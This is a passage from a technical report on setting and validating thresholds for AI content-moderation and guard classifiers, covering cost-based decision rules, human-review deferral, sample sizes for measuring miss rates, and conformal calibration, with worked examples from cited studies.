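- Recall: 75 of 133 unsafe prompts, or 56.4%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 65%.
- False-positive rate: 14 of 532 safe prompts, or 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 4.4%.

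Llama Guard 3's true recall could be lower than the measured 56.4%. If the two automatic classifiers used to label the prompts gave low scores to some unsafe ones, the test counted those prompts as safe and would not have recorded a miss if Llama Guard 3 passed them.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. With 43,393 unsafe prompts, the 95% interval around gpt-oss-safeguard's recall in the 14-model study is less than half a percentage point on either side of 24.9%. But moving the labelling cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 raises that recall from 18.3% to 33.4%. For a large benchmark with doubtful labels, a second recall figure from a relabelled sample would be more informative than a narrow interval.

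## What threshold do the costs of misses, false alarms and review imply?

To choose a threshold, an operator must know the recall and false-positive rate it produces and decide how much worse it is to release an unsafe item than to flag a safe one. Harsh and colleagues rank guard models by recall because they consider a miss the worse error, whereas Ofcom requires developers to report only the false-positive rate.

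### Recall first, or false alarms first

The case for putting recall first is that some harm cannot be undone. According to the OECD's *Meta Platforms Ran Hundreds of AI-Generated Child Abuse Ads* (2026), an incident database entry, Meta's automated ad review failed to block ads that reached over 29,000 users. Removing the ads later does not reverse the harm to the children. Misses also accumulate. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads that generated billions of impressions in the European Union.

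Another entry, OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026), states that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers tripled after Meta reduced automated moderation in early 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, blames Meta's policy changes. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, so this is weaker evidence than the ads.

The reason for strictly limiting false positives is mostly their volume. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems have deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that AI often handles the appeals too. False alarms also take people's time away from real cases. In Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*, child-protection officers complain that a flood of unusable reports from Meta is slowing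 their investigations. Chegini and colleagues compared classifiers at false-positive rates of 1% and below because of concerns like these.

Both arguments assume particular costs and a particular prevalence. The table compares releasing everything with using the classifier from the earlier million-item example, which flags 90% of unsafe items and 5% of safe ones.

| Prevalence | Unsafe items caught | False alarms | False alarms per unsafe item caught |
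|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 55.5 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier is worth using only if a miss is more than 55.5 times as costly as a false alarm. At 10%, it is worth using even if a miss is only slightly more than half as costly as a false alarm.

Recall alone cannot determine the threshold, because flagging everything gives 100% recall. At 1% prevalence, flagging everything would catch the remaining 1,000 unsafe items but add 940,500 false alarms, which is justified only if a miss is over 940 times as bad as a false alarm. At the same prevalence, Qwen3Guard's strict mode produces about 100 additional false alarms for each additional unsafe item it catches, so it is the better mode only for an operator who considers a miss at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

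### The threshold for two actions

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be a calibrated probability that an item is unsafe, $c_M$ the cost of a miss and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the item costs $p\,c_M$ on average, and flagging it costs $(1-p)\,c_F$. Flagging is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_F \le p\,c_M$, which rearranges to

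$$p \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the operator should flag an item with a 5% chance of being unsafe even though it is very likely safe. A classifier that outputs the more likely label uses a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

Prevalence does not appear in the formula because it is already part of $p$. An operator who applies 0.048 to a raw score, or to a score calibrated on a benchmark where half the items are unsafe, is misapplying the rule.

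The formula can also be used to work out what costs would justify a given threshold. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) cites internal documents according to which Meta's systems blocked ads only at 95% certainty of fraud. If that figure was a calibrated probability, the threshold implies that wrongly blocking one ad is as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ads through. That ratio might look reasonable to a company that loses revenue when it blocks an ad and whose users bear most of the cost of fraud. Regulation can shift some of that cost back to the company. If the European Commission confirms its preliminary findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

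The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the system does with a flag. Suppose a miss costs 100, wrongly holding a post for an hour costs 1, and wrongly deleting an account costs 50. The threshold is 0.01 for holding the post and 0.33 for deleting the account, so one classifier may need different thresholds for different actions.

### Release, refer or block

Many operators can also send an item to a person. Let $c_R$ be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Referring an item then costs $c_R$ whatever its probability. Release is cheaper than review when $p\,c_M < c_R$, and blocking is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_F < c_R$. The rule is therefore:

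- release if $p < c_R / c_M$
- block if $p > 1 - c_R / c_F$
- refer everything in between.

With costs of 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, the cutoffs are 0.01 and 0.80.

| Probability unsafe | Cost of releasing | Cost of referring | Cost of blocking | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.98 | Release |
| 0.03 | 3 | 1 | 4.85 | Refer |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1 | 2.5 | Refer |
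| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 0.5 | Block |

The rule refers items only if the lower cutoff is below the upper one, which requires

$$c_R < \frac{c_F\,c_M}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5, reviewing an item is worthwhile only if the review costs less than 4.76. If it costs more, the operator should release or block each item without review, using a single threshold of 0.048. If misses and false alarms cost the same, a review has to cost less than half as much as an error. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even point from a system's error rates and the share of items it refers for review. An operator can measure both on labelled data.

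### Reviewers who make mistakes

Two-cutoff schemes often assume perfect reviewers, as *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add a term for reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer is right with probability $a$, whether the item is safe or unsafe, the cost of referring it becomes

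$$c_R + (1-a)\bigl(p\,c_M + (1-p)\,c_F\bigr)$$

With the same costs of 100, 5 and 1, the cutoffs change as follows.

| Reviewer accuracy | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.013 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.017 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.13 |

Allowing for reviewer error moves the upper cutoff much further than the lower one. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time releases one in 20 unsafe items, at a cost of 100 each. For an item with a 50% chance of being unsafe, these errors add 2.5 to the expected cost of review, which equals the expected cost of blocking the item. An operator who assumes perfect reviewers will therefore refer many items that it would do better to block.

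Yu and colleagues tested their version of the rule on a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. A missed warm day cost 100, a false alarm 3 and an expert review 1. At the classifier's default threshold of 0.5, the average cost was about 2.6 a day. Lowering the threshold to suit these costs, without any review, reduced the average to 0.60. Keeping the default threshold and sending low-confidence days to perfect reviewers reduced it to 0.42. Changing the threshold alone saved almost as much as adding reviewers.

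Inaccurate reviewers eliminated the benefit of review. Yu and colleagues also tested a rule based on a learned estimate of the classifier's error risk, which cost 0.57 a day with perfect reviewers. With simulated reviewers who were right 70% of the time, it cost 1.99, or 1.56 when the rule accounted for their accuracy, both far above the 0.60 the operator could have achieved without reviewers. This was partly because the rule could choose only between review and the classifier's label at a threshold of 0.5, so it could not automatically raise an alarm on a day with, say, a 20% chance of being too warm.

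Sources disagree about how accurate human moderators are compared with current AI. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. It also reports that Meta employees say the systems frequently miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't. The rule needs $a$, reviewers' accuracy on the items the classifier refers, and neither claim gives it. Those items are probably harder than average, so an operator would have to measure $a$ by having experts re-check a sample of them.

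### Too few reviewers

The rule may refer more items than reviewers can handle. Yu and colleagues show that, if referrals do not affect one another, the operator should then refer the items on which review saves the most compared with the best automatic action. With costs of 100, 5 and 1 and perfect reviewers, review saves 1.5 on an item with a probability of 0.5, because blocking that item would cost only 2.5. It saves 3.8 on an item with a probability of 0.048, because releasing or blocking that item would cost about 4.8.

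When reviewers are scarce, they should therefore concentrate on items with probabilities around 0.048, most of which are safe. The common practice of referring items near 0.5, where the classifier is least confident, suits an operator for whom misses and false alarms are equally costly.

A shortage of reviewers effectively raises the cost of each review. If the operator has to set that cost at 3 instead of 1, the cutoffs become 0.03 and 0.40. Queues raise the cost further. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a platform where posts wait for review and treats the delay as a separate loss. People continue to see a post that stays visible while it waits, and a safe post that the platform hides during the wait may appear too late to matter.

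### What overconfidence does to the rule

The rule fails if the classifier is overconfident, because unsafe items then score below the release cutoff and never reach a reviewer. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, two general-purpose models needed a temperature of about 6 to correct their scores. For such a model, a raw score of 0.01 corresponds to a 0.32 probability that the item is unsafe, on traffic like the data used to fit the temperature. An operator who set the release cutoff at a raw score of 0.01 would accept an expected cost of up to 32 per released item to save a review that costs 1. A raw score of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of 0.56, so reviewers would see only items with true probabilities between 0.32 and 0.56.

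Yu and colleagues included a deliberately overconfident classifier in their river study. Its cost was 1.48 a day when they chose which days to review by its raw confidence, and 0.57 when they chose by a separate estimate of its error risk, fitted to labelled examples. Adding reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the raw scores determine which days they see. OLMo's confident misses limited the benefit of review in *Safety-Flag* in the same way.

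### Predicting when the moderating model is wrong

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a separate error estimate, in this case for content moderation. A general-purpose language model judges an item, and a small second model estimates the probability that the judgement is correct. The system accepts the judgement if this estimate reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person.

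The moderating model answers with one of four digits, which stand for no, yes, too little evidence, and a policy that doesn't cover the case. The operator can use the last two answers to decide whether an item needs a more senior reviewer or the policy needs rewriting. The second model is a ridge regression, a simple linear model. Its inputs are the probabilities of the answer tokens, the moderating model's written confidence, and whether the moderating model gave one of the two inconclusive answers. Bachar and colleagues trained it on about 3,500 examples from OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, and separately on about 800 from a set of short videos in 12 languages. They had the moderating models answer without reasoning first, because reasoning inflated the models' confidence and made calibration worse.

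For comparison, they also escalated items using simple scores, such as the probability of the most likely answer or its lead over the next one. On OpenAI's dataset, the second model ranked right judgements above wrong ones more reliably than these scores did for all seven moderating models, but the size of the gain varied widely. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o mini but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o.

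The table shows four of the seven. Each cell gives the result for the best simple score, then for the second model. The test sets had about 900 items, and the moderating model was wrong on 150 of them. The numbers of errors caught follow from the published F1 scores and escalation counts.

| Moderating model | Items escalated | Errors caught | Published cost | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
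| GPT-4o mini | 331 → 148 | 117 → 105 | $132 → $38 | 245 → 140 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 258 → 212 | 126 → 123 | $69 → $45 | 189 → 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 315 → 227 | 117 → 111 | $122 → $77 | 235 → 184 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 248 → 162 | 120 → 108 | $74 → $41 | 189 → 146 |

For GPT-4o mini, the second model cut escalations by more than half and the published cost by 71%. But the published cost differs from what an operator would spend. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error, so catching an error saves 0.36 of its cost. Their formula adds the full cost of each error the system accepts without review and also subtracts the full cost of each error it escalates. This makes the saving appear to be 1.36 times the cost of an error, almost four times the real figure. Elkan warns against measuring the entries in a cost table from different baselines in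 this way.

In the last column, each uncaught error counts as 1 and each review as 0.64. The second model still has a lower total than the simple score in every case. But accepting every judgement without review would give a total of 150, which is lower still for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

This follows from the high cost of a review. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when users leave, and assigned the same cost to misses and false alarms. If either error costs 1, a review is worth paying for only if it costs less than 0.5. Of the 148 GPT-4o mini judgements that the second model escalated, 105 were wrong. If every answer had been a yes or a no, reversing all 148 would have left 88 errors in total and required no reviewers.

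The results could be quite different for severe harms. In all four rows, the second model catches fewer errors than the simple score. At these thresholds, the simple score has the lower total cost once an error costs more than about 7 to 15 reviews, depending on the moderating model. An operator with such costs would lower the second model's threshold for escalation, and that model's better ranking suggests that it would probably then have the lower total cost, at least for GPT-4o mini. Bachar and colleagues tested only review costs between 0.4 and 0.9 times the cost of an error, so their results don't settle this.

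The method was also less reliable on videos, where AUROC rose from 0.840 to 0.887 for GPT-4o mini but fell from 0.752 to 0.683 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each test set contained only 45 errors.

The river study by Yu and colleagues gives another reason for caution. A learned error estimate that used six groups of signals led to lower costs than raw confidence on only six of 12 standard classifiers. Yu and colleagues then recalibrated the confidence scores on the same labelled data, allowing a different correction for each predicted label. This simple method did about as well as the learned estimate. Bachar and colleagues compared their second model only with uncorrected scores, so an operator should try recalibration first.

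### Telling a model the costs

Some operators may prefer to state the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this approach with eight language models on several tasks. One task was to predict whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each item came with a hint giving a simple rule's accuracy on similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

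When no costs were stated, the models escalated at very different levels of accuracy. DiSorbo and Ju estimated that GPT-5 mini escalated half the time at 53% accuracy and GPT-5 nano at 91%. Two models escalated more than half the time even at the highest accuracy. If acting on a wrong answer costs $R$ times as much as escalating, it is best to escalate when accuracy is below $1 - 1/R$. GPT-5 mini therefore behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as escalating, and GPT-5 nano as if it cost about eleven times as much.

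DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
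| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination made the wrong choice on about one item in eight. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected cost raised its score to nearly 100%, but only because the hint supplied the accuracy. Without the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

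The fine-tuned model had thus learned a calculation that ordinary software can do exactly. An operator with a calibrated score is better off applying the cutoffs in code, where changing one of the costs doesn't require a new prompt or more training. Estimating the probability is harder. GPT-5 mini overestimated its own accuracy on the Wikipedia comments by up to 27 percentage points, as inferred from how often it escalated without a hint.

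### Harms without an agreed price

The derivation gives every miss the same cost, although missing a death threat does more harm than missing a swear word. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) proposes giving each item its own cost, based for example on how strongly annotators agreed about it. By this measure, a model with an error rate of 5% could have a weighted error of 1.8% if most of its mistakes were on ambiguous items. However, annotator agreement measures how clear a violation is, and a veiled threat may divide annotators but still be among the most harmful items on the platform.

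When people disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, an operator can work with a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends different metrics for settings where costs are known and settings where they are uncertain or vary. If one group thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 200 times as bad, their thresholds are 0.048 and 0.005. They disagree only about items with probabilities between those two values, and there may be few enough of these to send to reviewers.

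An operator can also set limits on errors instead of assigning costs to them. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) requires that a system automatically allow no more than 5% of hateful posts and automatically flag no more than 10% of non-hateful posts. It then picks the pair of cutoffs that sends the fewest items to reviewers while satisfying both limits. Some pair always qualifies, because sending everything to review satisfies both limits, but the operator may not have enough reviewers. The limits also don't account for prevalence. If 1% of a million items are hateful, they would permit 500 misses and 99,000 false alarms.

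For severe harms, an operator can require a minimum recall in each category, because a single minimum for all unsafe content is not enough. If 200 of the platform's 10,000 unsafe items are threats, an overall recall of 90% allows 1,000 misses, which could include every threat. A minimum for each category prevents this, but it requires a classifier that scores each category separately, as Iris Content Guard does.

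A recall floor still implies how many false alarms the operator will accept to catch one more violation. If catching 95% of threats requires flagging everything with at least a 0.002 probability of being a threat, the operator is accepting up to 499 false alarms for one more threat caught. It may accept that ratio for threats but not for profanity. Calculating the ratio for each category shows the people responsible for the policy what they are agreeing to. If the cost rule alone gives a lower threshold than the floor requires, the operator should use the lower one, since the floor only sets a minimum recall.

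## How should a threshold be chosen and tested before release?

A cost rule or a recall floor gives an operator a target. To find out whether a threshold meets it, the operator needs labelled items that played no part in choosing the threshold. The steps should come in this order:

1. Fix the policy, the model version, the prompt, the decoding settings and the formula that produces the score.
2. Write down the pass criterion for each category of harm and each language.
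3. Collect items from the traffic that the classifier will handle, and have people label them under the policy.
4. Divide the labelled items into two parts.
5. Choose the thresholds on one part.
6. Test them once on the other part, and report recall and the false-positive rate by category and language, with intervals.

### Before the test

Step 1 covers anything that can change a score. The *Safety-Flag* tests showed that even the choice of which answer letter stands for flagging can do so. Bista and colleagues, who tested thresholds for a phishing filter, advise operators to freeze the whole scoring procedure before calibrating it. After any change to the model or prompt, they advise collecting and scoring fresh calibration items, then setting a new threshold.

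Evaluators have to set the pass criterion before they see the results, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. For threats in Spanish, the criterion might require a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate below 5% and a false-positive rate of at most 3%. It should also state what happens if the classifier fails, such as sending content in that category to reviewers.

Safe and unsafe items should come from the same stream of traffic. Bista and colleagues combined several public collections of email, and a simple text classifier could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time. They acknowledge that a phishing filter could therefore score well partly by recognizing the collections. If near-identical copies of a spam message appear in both the data used to choose the threshold and the test data, the test partly repeats the earlier data. Bista and colleagues removed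 duplicates for this reason, and a platform should also keep all of a user's posts in one of the two sets.

Testing once matters because each additional test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an operator tests ten versions of a prompt, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on 299 unsafe items. Each version has about a 5% chance of missing none of them. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one version missed none would be about 40%. The operator should instead compare the prompts on the part of the data used for choosing thresholds. If the chosen version then fails the test, the next attempt needs new test items.

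### How many unsafe items are enough?

If a classifier's true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it misses none of $n$ randomly chosen unsafe items is $(1-m)^n$. With $m$ at 1% and $n$ at 299, that chance is 4.95%, and it is lower for any higher miss rate. Finding no misses among 299 such items therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

The same reasoning applies when the classifier misses some items. The upper bound is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. Five misses among 500 unsafe items is an observed rate of 1%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.1%. The table gives the number of unsafe items an operator needs to put the upper bound at or below a given limit.

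| Limit on the miss rate | No misses | 1 miss | 2 misses | 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 103 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 1,049 |

The smallest sample in each row is rarely the best choice, because good classifiers often fail a test that small. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the last row, has only a 22% chance of passing with 299 items and no misses allowed. With 1,049 items and up to five misses allowed, its chance of passing is 57%. An operator who expects the classifier to be only slightly better than the limit needs a much larger sample.

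Labelling mistakes also matter more at strict limits. If the test allows no misses, a classifier can fail because it correctly allowed a single safe item that someone had mislabelled as unsafe. If the operator re-examines only the apparent misses and removes the doubtful ones, measured recall can only rise. It is fairer to have experts relabel the misses together with a random sample of all other items, including those labelled safe, without seeing the classifier's decisions.

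The false-positive rate is easier to measure because safe items are plentiful. With 100 false alarms among 2,000 safe items, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 6.0%.

These numbers apply to each group the operator wants to measure separately. Ten categories in five languages make 50 groups, which would need 14,950 unsafe items at 299 each. If a group has only 20 unsafe items and the classifier misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group is still 14%.

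The error rate also depends on how the operator uses the group results. If every group must pass before anything launches, the chance of launching with a particular group over its limit is at most 5%, because that group would have to pass its own test by luck. If the operator instead launches whichever groups pass, the chance of at least one mistaken pass grows with the number of groups. With 20 groups all exactly at their limits, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

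### Finding the unsafe items

At 1% prevalence, an operator who samples at random has to label about 30,000 items to find 299 unsafe ones. A single category can require far more labels. In the earlier example, 200 of a million items were threats, so finding 59 of them at random, the minimum for a 5% limit, would take about 295,000 labels.

Targeted sampling draws from groups where unsafe items are more common, such as items that users report or that another classifier scores highly. Suppose 10,000 of a million items are unsafe, and a second classifier picks out 50,000 items that include 8,000 of the unsafe ones. An operator who samples only from this group needs about 1,870 labels to find 299 unsafe items, 94% fewer than with random sampling from the full million.

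Selecting items with a second classifier biases the recall estimate, since the unsafe items it finds are probably easier for the classifier under test too. Suppose the selected group contains 80% of all unsafe items, and the classifier under test catches 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Its true recall is 90%, but the estimate from the selected group would be 95%, which halves the apparent miss rate. Selecting items with the classifier under test would bias the estimate even more. Its measured recall would be 100%, because the sample would contain only items it had flagged.

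The operator can remove the bias by sampling both groups at known rates and weighting each sampled item by the number of items it represents. Each of 1,870 labeled items from the selected group would represent about 27 items, and each of 10,000 labeled items from the other 950,000 would represent 95. The second sample would contain only about 21 unsafe items, and the classifier would miss about six of them. After weighting, those six would account for more than half of the estimated misses on the platform.

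This reduces the saving from 94% of the labels to about a quarter. The combined sample of about 11,900 labels estimates the miss rate with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, which a purely random sample would need about 15,500 labels to match. If the second classifier had picked out 98% of the unsafe items instead of 80%, a sample divided well between the items it picked out and the rest would have saved about 70%. Targeted sampling therefore saves the most labels when the classifier used for the search misses very few unsafe items, and an operator can learn how many it misses only by labelling some of the items it did not pick out.

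The table of sample sizes doesn't apply directly to a weighted sample. A fifth of the unsafe content is outside the selected group. Even if the classifier missed nothing in either group, the 21 unsafe items from outside the selected group would support only the claim that its miss rate there is below 13%.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration sets a threshold by rank, without treating the score as a probability. To limit misses, the operator collects only unsafe items, scores them and sorts the scores. With 499 items and a 2% limit on misses, the operator sets the threshold at the 10th lowest score and flags everything that scores at or above it.

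The reason is a symmetry. If a new unsafe item comes from the same population as the 499, it is equally likely to take any of the 500 places when all of them are ranked together. The classifier misses it only if its score is below the 10th lowest of the original items, which puts it in one of the bottom ten places. The probability of that is at most 10/500, or 2%. For $n$ items and a limit of $\alpha$, the operator uses the $k$th lowest score, where

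$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If $k$ is zero, the sample is too small. A limit of 2% needs at least 49 unsafe items, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99.

The 2% miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and its 10th-lowest score may be too high by chance. With continuous scores, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold with a true miss rate above 2%. For 95% of sets, the true miss rate is at most about 3.1%, which is also the 95% upper bound from an ordinary test with nine misses among 499 items.

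| Threshold, from 499 unsafe items | Average miss rate | 95% bound for a single set |
|---|---|---|
| 10th-lowest score | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 5th-lowest score | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Lowest score | 0.2% | 0.6% |

An operator who wants 95% confidence that this particular threshold misses less than 2% should therefore use the fifth-lowest score. The operator has to choose the rank before looking at the scores, because picking one afterwards for its convenient false-positive rate invalidates the guarantee.

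The guarantee covers unsafe content as a whole, so a category with its own miss-rate limit, such as threats, needs its own calibration items. A small calibration set is valid but imprecise. For example, setting the threshold at the lowest score among 49 threats gives an average miss rate of 2%, with a 95% upper bound of 5.9%.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a version in which the operator sets the required confidence in advance. The paper studies language models that extract names, fill in structured records or answer questions, and that withhold an answer when the score is too low. Kotte tests candidate thresholds on calibration data from the strictest downwards, stops at the first one that fails, and keeps the last one that passed. This limits the chance of accepting a bad threshold to 10%, even though the procedure tests many. Simple rules without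 this guarantee exceeded the chosen error limit in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings.

Kotte also proposes a check before any calibration. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and the operator wants at most a share $\alpha$ of the released answers to be wrong, the system has to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them, however good its scores are. The same arithmetic works for content. At a prevalence of 1%, a platform that wants at most 0.1% of released items to be unsafe has to withhold at least 9,009 items in a million. The classifier in the earlier example withholds 58,500 and still doesn't quite get there, at 0.106%. For rare harms, this minimum is usually affordable, and most of the cost comes from safe items that score as high as unsafe ones.

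The assumption most likely to fail is that the calibration data and the deployment data come from the same population. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. In 14 of the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate was above the limit, the error rate among released answers was also above it. An operator who calibrates on a public benchmark and deploys on its own platform is making the same kind of transfer. Even a threshold that was right at launch needs auditing afterwards.

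### What coarse scores do to the guarantee

Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on email, using the guarantee to limit false alarms instead of misses. They wanted to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. Their method scores 2,000 legitimate emails and flags a new email only if at most 19 of them score as high or higher. This reverses the rule for recall and doesn't guarantee how much phishing the filter catches.

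The study compared BERT, a small 2018 model fine-tuned for the task, with two prompted models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. It also set an ordinary threshold for each model on a separate validation set. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones. About 71% of the unwanted emails in the whole collection were spam, so the results concern unwanted email in general more than phishing.

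| Classifier | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: recall | False-positive rate | Conformal threshold: recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Recalibration did not change the two prompted models' decisions. Bista and colleagues tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which replaces each score with a value from a rising step function fitted to labelled data. Neither method can separate emails with the same score. With only 10 or 11 distinct scores, the threshold fell between the same two scores every time, and recall and the false-positive rate matched those of the ordinary threshold.

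The conformal threshold met the 1% limit, but for GPT-4o it cut recall from 88.7% to 56.4%. The filter flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails at one GPT-4o score and 1.5% at the next score down, with no threshold available in between. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this purpose. That is the right use of such a test, because a threshold can satisfy its guarantee and still leave the filter with too little recall to be useful.

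Averaging several runs raised recall by producing more distinct scores. With random sampling turned on, a single GPT-4o run gave 33 distinct scores and a recall of 28.5% at the conformal threshold. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and a recall of 73.2%. The false-positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases. Recall varied this much for the same model and the same 1% limit, depending on the decoding settings and the number of runs, which is a good reason to fix both in step 1.

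The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. Claude's ordinary threshold was meant to flag at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, but it flagged 4.0% of the legitimate test emails. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so either the validation emails differed from the test emails or the rule for setting the ordinary threshold mishandled tied scores. A careful operator would count the emails each threshold actually flags, including ties, and might well choose the conformal threshold without using the theory. Bista and colleagues note that both methods choose from the same list of possible thresholds.

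They also show that the false-positive rate depends on the size and source of the calibration set. When they calibrated BERT on 100 legitimate emails, the rate averaged 0.6% over repeated draws, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some draws exceeded the limit. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, and they recommend using at least that many. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one source and tested it on legitimate emails from another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the limit.

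Coarse scores can make the conformal method flag everything when an operator uses it to limit misses. Suppose a prompted model gives a score of 0 to most safe items and to 3% of unsafe ones. Among 499 unsafe calibration items, about 15 would score 0, so a threshold set at the 10th-lowest score would be 0 and the rule would flag every item. The guarantee would hold, but the classifier would be useless. Reasoning models are particularly prone to this because their scores cluster near 0 and 1.

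### Two simple rules, and a perfect score that was luck

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used two simpler rules to set thresholds for three toxic-text classifiers. They built the classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B by adding a layer that returns a score, so the classifiers don't generate a label as text. They set both thresholds using the same 100 harmful and 100 benign statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset.

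One rule picks the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The other uses the lowest score that any of the 100 harmful statements received, so the classifier misses none of them. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Classifier | Youden threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Lowest harmful score | Recall | False-positive rate |
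|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 0.15 | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

The Youden index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of false-positive rate. Because safe items usually far outnumber unsafe ones, this equal weighting implies that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If 1% of items are unsafe, maximizing the index is the right choice only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1%, the ratio is 999. An operator who has already worked out a threshold from the relative harm of the two errors has no reason to use the Youden index as well.

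Setting the threshold at the lowest score among the harmful statements can cause many false alarms. For BERT, it removes 14 misses among the 100 harmful statements and adds 53 false alarms among the 100 benign ones. On a platform with a million items, 1% of them unsafe, the same rates would mean 1,400 more catches and about 525,000 more false alarms, or 375 for each additional catch. The threshold also depends on a single statement, and if that statement is mislabeled, the operator gets the extra false alarms for no benefit.

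Llama-3.1-8B seems to avoid the tradeoff, with no misses and three false alarms at a threshold of 0.80. However, Kezins and colleagues also used a set of 10,000 ToxiGen statements labelled harmful, and all three classifiers scored some of these between 0.002 and 0.070, well below both thresholds. Some of those labels may be wrong, but finding no misses on 100 statements had not ruled out such misses.

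Setting the threshold at the lowest of 100 harmful scores is the conformal rule with $k = 1$. At that threshold, the classifier will miss about 1% of new harmful statements on average, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for a single calibration set is 3.0%. Among 10,000 harmful statements from the same population, an operator should therefore expect about 100 misses and could easily have more than 200. The rule guarantees the 100% recall in the table, so recall at that threshold can be measured only on new items.

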